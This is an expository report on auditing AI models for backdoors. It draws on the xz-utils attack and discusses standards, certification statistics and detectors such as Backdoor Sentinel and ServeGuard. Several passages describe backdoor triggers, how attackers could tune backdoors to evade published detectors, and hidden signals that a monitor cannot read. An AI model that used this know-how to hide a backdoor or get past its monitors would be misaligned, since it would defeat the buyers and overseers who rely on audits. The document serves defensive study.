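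In early 2024, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz-utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, contained a backdoor that targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely. According to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, someone using the name Jia Tan inserted it over three years as one of the project's maintainers.

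The attacker avoided the code that a reviewer would read most closely. Most of the backdoor was in two compressed files that looked like test data, although no test in version 5.6.0 used them. A line that triggered their extraction was in the release archives, which Linux distributions use to build their packages, but not in the public repository. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) argues that isolating the build phases from each other would have kept the test files out of the program.

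The backdoor also depended on specific conditions, much as a model's backdoor depends on a trigger. The build script added it only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package on certain Linux systems. The compiled code stayed inactive unless the SSH server ran it in particular circumstances, and it checked for debugging tools.

Freund, a software developer, discovered the xz backdoor while investigating a performance problem. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that SSH logins were using a lot of processing time on a test version of Debian, and that valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was showing errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to xz and published the findings on March 29, 2024, before most distributions had adopted the affected versions. Malka attributes the discovery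 to Freund's diligence and perhaps luck.

A backdoor in a model's weights might not cause a delay like this. Changing the weights' values doesn't change how many calculations the model does for each token, so the backdoored model runs as fast as the original. Its output probabilities may still reveal the backdoor, as they did in Bulut's comparison of outputs, but only if someone measures them.

The xz attack also shows that signatures and inventories give little protection against an insider. In the discussion after Freund's report, Liguori (2024) pointed out that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key. An inventory would have listed xz 5.6.0 correctly and raised no alarm, though it would have helped companies find affected machines afterwards.

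Reproducible builds might have exposed the xz attack, but only if someone had compared builds from independently obtained sources. Rebuilding xz from the tampered archive alone would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes rebuilding such packages from source archives obtained independently and checking that the results match. Because the attacker's script acted only on Debian and RPM builds, a comparison on another kind of system might have shown no difference.

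Comparing versions could also have helped. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this after the attack. GPT-5 summarised the differences between the compiled code of version 5.6.0 and that of an earlier release, and classified them as malicious. GPT-5 mini classified the changes as harmless when using its own summaries, but detected the attack when using GPT-5's. The attack was already famous, so the models' training data may have included information about it.

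### Discipline and confidence

The case for treating a model audit like a code audit is mainly about procedure. Writing a threat model makes the auditors decide what to look for before they begin. OSTIF notes that the report on PHP's 2024 audit also lists the tasks the auditors left out, some for lack of time, so readers can see what nobody checked. The team that audited OpenVPN left its fuzzing programs and analysis rules with the developers, who can run them on later versions. A model auditor can likewise leave behind every trigger and test task for the organisation to try on each new delivery.

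The team's mix of skills also matters. Over a third of the findings in the OpenVPN audit were in a Windows service that runs with the system's highest privileges. Heuse credits this to two team members who examined the service as closely as others examined the encryption. A model audit needs a similar mix, since a specialist in weight analysis may overlook a hostile chat template. Auditors can follow all of these practices without understanding every weight.

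One objection to the word "audit" is that it suggests more assurance than a clean result for a model can support. A code audit can miss a critical flaw, but the auditors know which functions they read. If someone finds the flaw later, the auditors can see which line they overlooked and search other programs for the same mistake. A model auditor often can't explain a missed flaw this way. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are also undetectable by any efficient method.

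The objection is right about what a clean result means, but auditors should respond by reporting results differently rather than abandoning the procedure. In a code audit, a report of "no critical findings" already needs a list of what the auditors examined. In a model audit, it also needs to state which kinds of backdoor they searched for and how often their methods find each kind. If the auditors used Bulut's weight review on the contractor's coding model, their report should give the method's detection rate for requests sent to a new host and state that in tests it never caught a one-character change to the host name. A customer who is told only that the model "passed a security audit" cannot know that the audit could not rule out such a change.

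## Existing standards and the obstacles to a common protocol

Someone has to decide how much searching for backdoors is enough, even if an audit report lists the kinds the auditors searched for and how often their methods find each one. A common protocol would set one standard for many buyers, who could then reuse each other's results. Under current standards, an organisation should test a model it adopts, but it mostly chooses the tests itself.

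### What the European standard requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard for AI systems that organisations intend to deploy. It assigns duties by role. A "system operator" deploys a model, and a "developer" creates or adapts one. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model before using it therefore has the duties of both roles. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

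| Provision | Duty | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Assess the AI-specific risks of any external component | Both | Required |
| 5.2.3-2 | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model | Operator | Required |
| 5.2.3-3 | Rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use | Both | Required |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release hashes of model components | Developer | Required |
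| 5.2.5-2 | Test the system before deployment, with the developer's support | Operator | Required |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Both | Recommended |
| 5.4.1-2 | Test a major update as if it were a new model | Developer | Recommended |

A company might choose a poorly documented model because nobody else supplies a suitable one. It must also assess the risks, add controls and explain its choice to the system's users.

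ETSI doesn't specify any test of the weights, trigger search or minimum score. A company could therefore rerun a few benchmarks on ProjectDiscovery's backdoored coding model, get good scores and satisfy provision 5.2.3-3.

It is less clear whether the company would satisfy the whole standard. ETSI also requires operators and developers to ensure their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, and it counts data poisoning as one. A strict assessor could conclude that the company should have looked for a backdoor, while a lenient one might accept a paragraph in the threat model. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity and could settle the question, but Wired-Gov, a public-sector news service, described it in January 2026 as still in development.

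ETSI assumes that if developers discover poisoned data, they will do so after training. It therefore requires them to record where they got public training data, and recommends noting the web address and date. With these records, a developer can find out whether a later report of poisoning affects its models. The records are less useful to a buyer who has to decide before anyone has reported a problem.

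National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation behind the standard in its catalogue entry for the Estonian version (EVS, 2025). European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a buyer who wants a supplier to follow this one should require it in the contract.

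### Other standards and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certified supplier can still deliver a model with a backdoor, because the certificate applies to the supplier's management system and not to the model. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, recommends that organisations monitor the pre-trained models they use, but it doesn't specify how much risk to accept.

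OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is more specific about third-party models. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models includes the supply chain and the poisoning of data and models. OWASP recommends checking signatures and hashes, and running adversarial tests on a third-party model before choosing it. The Coalition for Secure AI's signing guide covers the signature and hash checks in detail.

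According to ETSI (2026), a one-time audit is no longer sufficient for systems that their makers keep updating and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 instead describes automated, continuous conformity checks. These would help with monthly deliveries from a contractor, but they only repeat the tests the organisation has chosen. ETSI (2026) also plans a further report that applies EN 304 223 to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

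Official schemes are still in development. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote a non-binding guide to conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act to help companies until harmonised European standards are ready. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on an EU programme that could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. Britain's standards body, BSI, has launched an assurance scheme for the performance of large language models, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026).

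### Audits of developers

The most prominent new audits of 2026 examine the companies that develop models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors.

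The OpenAI pilots are limited in time and subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

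Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough. A model can cause harm inside the developer's company before release, and some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. These are good reasons for auditors to work inside the company. But a buyer usually receives only the final version and has to decide whether to use it.

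| | Audit of a developer | Buyer's acceptance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the company understand and control the risks of its models? | Should we deploy this model for this purpose? |
| Evidence | Internal models, training processes, staff and safety procedures | Delivered files, the supplier's records and tests of the planned configuration |
| Timing | During development or once a year | Before deployment and after each relevant change |
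| Result | A report, often with a public version | Acceptance, restrictions or rejection |

A buyer can use a developer's audit as evidence about a base model. For example, if the auditors examined how the developer protects its training data, their findings should affect the buyer's estimate of how likely a backdoor is. But the audit doesn't cover a contractor's fine-tune or an altered copy on a public hub.

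### Agreed reference models

To compare detectors fairly, testers need to run them on the same clean and backdoored models. TrojAI, which tested detectors on secret models, offers a precedent for certifying detectors. NIST published the results on a leaderboard. Reese and colleagues write that researchers around the world used the programme's public datasets, although outside involvement was lower than hoped.

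A certification set would have to be large. Suppose a certifier wants 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 90% of one kind of backdoor. If the detector must catch every one in the set, the set needs 29 backdoored models of that kind, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Ten kinds would take 290 models. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1% takes 299 clean models as well. The total is 589 models for a single model family and size.

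Even then, a good detector could easily fail. One that finds 95% of a certain kind of backdoor has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. A certifier could use more models and allow a few misses, but making hundreds of realistic versions of a large model is expensive. Several buyers or governments could share the cost.

A certificate could also mislead buyers if attackers use methods that the reference set doesn't include. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on one type of AI often fails on another. If a set contains only one trigger and output, as in the main test of Microsoft's scanner, the certificate should name that backdoor and cover no others. The set should also include clean models that are easy to mistake for backdoored ones, such as fine-tunes that legitimately send requests to a new host.

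Reference models also become outdated. TrojAI could not begin work on large language models until Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023. A certifier would have to keep adding new architectures and attacks, and retest detectors that had already passed.

### Ageing benchmarks

Behavioural tests go out of date faster than reference models because suppliers can train on them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training simply taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, but a buyer has the same difficulty with any public test of a model's behaviour.

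Private tests, such as CAISI's, reduce this problem, but a supplier can't check a disputed result and another auditor can't repeat it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

As a compromise, organisers could divide each benchmark into a stable public part and a private part that they replace regularly. The public part would let buyers compare models over time, and a much lower score on the private part would suggest that the supplier had trained on the public questions. The organisers could publish private questions when they retire them, so that others can check how good the test was. However, scores on the private part would be hard to compare from year to year if its difficulty changed.

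### Thresholds

ETSI lets operators choose their security controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk. A good argument for this is that no single pass mark suits every operator. In the worked example of the contractor's model, a company that could lose $200,000 to a backdoor could accept a 9% chance of one, while a company that could lose $500 million could accept only a 0.004% chance.

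If each company decides for itself what error rates to accept, suppliers could look for lenient buyers, and small companies may not be able to work out suitable rates. A standard could define several levels of assurance, with stricter tests for models that handle payments or control machinery, but it would still have to specify the error rates for each level. Nobody has measured how often delivered models contain backdoors, so a buyer can't calculate the probability that a flagged model has one, even if the detector's error rates are well known.

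It may be easier to agree on how to report results. A standard could require developers of backdoor detectors to report the detection rate for each kind of backdoor at a false positive rate of 1%, and the number of models tested. Buyers could then compare detectors and still set their own limits. OpenAI similarly recommends that evaluation reports state the claim a test was designed to support. For an acceptance audit, the claim might be "the model doesn't send requests to unlisted hosts on ordinary coding tasks", which is much narrower than "the model is safe".

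Cotra objects to focusing on verification too early, because developers rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is less of a problem for the simpler parts of an acceptance audit, where a claim about a file's hash or a model's list of approved hosts can be precise enough to check today. The objection applies in full to a claim that a model contains no backdoor of any kind.

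### Publishing methods that attackers can read

If auditors publish their methods, other researchers can find mistakes and buyers can judge what a clean result means. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards from opaque judgments. But an attacker can also download a published detector and privately keep changing a backdoored model until it passes, without anyone noticing the failed attempts.

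Keeping the detector secret helps only until someone leaks it or works out how it behaves, which suppliers can do by submitting many models and watching which ones pass. Secrecy also prevents buyers from noticing the detector's weaknesses, such as missing one-character changes to a host name.

TrojAI's secret test models make it harder for developers to tune a detector to the test, but they don't stop an attacker from tuning a backdoor to a published detector. A certifier therefore also needs a team that knows exactly how the detector works and tries to evade it. The certifier could then publish two detection rates, one for ordinary backdoors and one for backdoors the team designed to evade the detector.

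An individual buyer can use published methods and still keep some details secret, for example by choosing test tasks at random from a large private collection without telling the supplier which ones. This makes it harder to prepare a model for the exact test, though an attacker who hides a backdoor behind a rare trigger may not need to know the tasks.

### Access and trade secrets

Auditors find more when they can see how a developer made a model, but developers want to protect that information. Even when they release a model's weights, they often keep the training data secret. In EN 304 223, ETSI addresses both interests. It recommends that developers document their sources of training data and make the documentation available to operators. It also recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs allow operators to reverse engineer the training data or other non-public aspects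 of the model.

One solution is to let auditors see secret material but restrict what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning.

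The terms of access matter too. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticised the narrow scope of OpenAI's pilots, saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A buyer who hires an auditor should ask the supplier for the same right.

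Another approach is to give auditors only the data they need. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose this for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise. The provider keeps the weights secret but agrees by contract to give the auditor these predictions. The auditor measures

D_t = mean squared difference between the noise predictions at steps t and t − 1.

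If D_t jumps well above its usual range, a trigger may be active. The usual range comes from 500 clean examples that the provider supplies. Across five types of attack, the method's average detection accuracy was 11% higher than that of earlier defences.

The method works on individual inputs, so the auditor will see a jump only if the records include a prompt with the trigger. It also relies on the provider to supply genuine records and clean examples. It is therefore better suited to an honest provider that has unknowingly used a backdoored model than to one that planted the backdoor. It doesn't apply directly to language models, which don't generate text through these noise predictions.

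*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) certifies a LoRA adapter using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The publisher releases the adapter's matrix B but keeps matrix A secret. Matrix A determines which parts of the model's internal state the adapter can read.

The method assumes that the deployer uses a monitor that reads part of the model's internal state. Let M be the public matrix that describes what the monitor reads. If x is a change to the internal state for which Mx = 0, the monitor can't detect it. An ordinary adapter might still respond to x, so an attacker could use it as a hidden signal. To prevent this, the publisher builds the adapter so that

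A = CM, and therefore BAx = BCMx = 0 whenever Mx = 0,

where C is another secret matrix.

Suppose the internal state contains three numbers and the monitor reads the first two. If C is (2, −1), the adapter reads 2x₁ − x₂ and ignores x₃. A hidden signal of (0, 0, 5) therefore has no effect on the adapter. The publisher proves that A has this form without revealing A or C. In Dahlem and Vieira's implementation, a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds to create and less than 0.35 seconds to check.

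The certificate covers only signals that the chosen monitor can't read. A model with a backdoor that uses signals the monitor can read may still receive a valid certificate, and someone then has to recognise the backdoor in the monitor's output. The buyer also has to trust the base model. Even so, the method gives an exact guarantee about one attack route, which a detector's score can't provide.

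### Competence and independence

Buyers need a way to tell whether the kind of red team or certification body that Reese and colleagues recommend is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but assessing a company's policies takes different skills from analysing a model's weights.

According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a UK government policy paper, more than 524 companies worked in the country's AI assurance market in 2024 and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of this market. The number of firms is a poor guide to competence, because the figures don't cover how many firms can search for a backdoor or how many buyers ask them to. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported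 that the government launched a consortium on AI assurance in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing.

An accreditation body could test auditors directly by giving them a mixture of clean and backdoored models. The auditors' poor results in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise suggest that such a test would be difficult. If the body required near-perfect results, it might be unable to accredit anyone. It could instead publish each auditor's error rates, with confidence intervals because the number of test models would be small.

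Evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month before Anthropic published this rule, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants, and also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has at the company.

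Strict rules would exclude some of the few people who understand these models well enough to audit them, at least for now. METR's disclosure lets readers take its ties into account but doesn't remove them. In an acceptance audit, the buyer can avoid part of the problem by choosing and paying the auditor. If every buyer does this, though, a popular supplier may face dozens of separate audits of the same model. A supplier-funded audit avoids the repetition but gives the auditor a reason to please the supplier. Buyers could share the cost through a common fund that assigns the auditors.

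### Recognition across borders and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408), offers a precedent for reusing audits across borders. A vendor first writes a "security target", which describes the threats the product should resist and how it does so. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Other participating countries recognise the certificate, so the vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each one.

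Groups of buyers or governments can also write a "protection profile", a common set of requirements for a type of product such as a firewall. A profile for coding models could list the kinds of backdoor an auditor must search for, including one-character changes to host names. Without one, a supplier could write a narrow target that leaves out the attacks its model is least likely to resist.

The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, which doesn't necessarily make it more secure. Since 2014, member countries have mostly recognized each other's evaluations only at the two lowest levels or under profiles that the members developed together. Governments were evidently less willing to rely on each other's deeper evaluations.

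An evaluation can take many months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The benefits are harder to measure. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the American programme had led to the discovery of software flaws and improvements in vendors' development processes, but that its effectiveness was difficult to demonstrate because it lacked performance measures. An AI scheme could avoid this problem by recording from the start which faults its audits find and which emerge later in approved models.

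A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product, so frequent updates would be a problem for a similar scheme covering AI models. A contractor might deliver a new version of a model every month. The scheme could certify the detectors and auditors once and let them examine each delivery, which would cost less than a full evaluation every time.

Countries have made some progress towards common requirements. European standards bodies share a single standard, EN 304 223, and the UK plans to align its own code of practice with it, according to Wired-Gov. Recognising another country's test results requires more trust than adopting its standard. It also requires results that identify the model tested, and most ratings from China's CAICT don't.

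### Liability

If a model passes an audit but a backdoor in it later activates, the buyer may want compensation from the supplier, the auditor or both. ETSI accepts no liability for damage from the use of its standard. It recommends that operators obtain assurance that any outside party responsible for a security risk can manage that risk, but it leaves contracts and the law to determine who bears the losses.

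The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damage to personal property, so a company that loses billing data to a backdoored model would have to rely mainly on its contract or other laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, so the maker of a free model may not be liable under it.

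A contract could make the auditor liable for careless work, such as skipping a test that the report claims it ran. Carelessness is fairly easy to judge if the auditor has kept records. Liability for every missed backdoor would give the auditor a stronger incentive to search carefully. But some backdoors are provably undetectable, so an auditor might refuse such a contract or charge a large premium.

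The contractor example shows why the premium would be hard to set. Suppose the auditor must pay $5 million for each missed backdoor. If 1 in 1,000 deliveries has a backdoor of the type the weight review detects best, a model that passes has a 0.015% chance of having one, and the expected payment is $750. If 1 in 100 deliveries has one, the expected payment is about $7,500. If the attacker uses a type that the review never catches, the expected payment is about $5,000 even at the original rate.

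An insurer may be unable to spread such losses over many audits because the losses are not independent. Thousands of companies may use fine-tunes of the same base model, and a single undetected backdoor in it could lead to claims from all of them at once.
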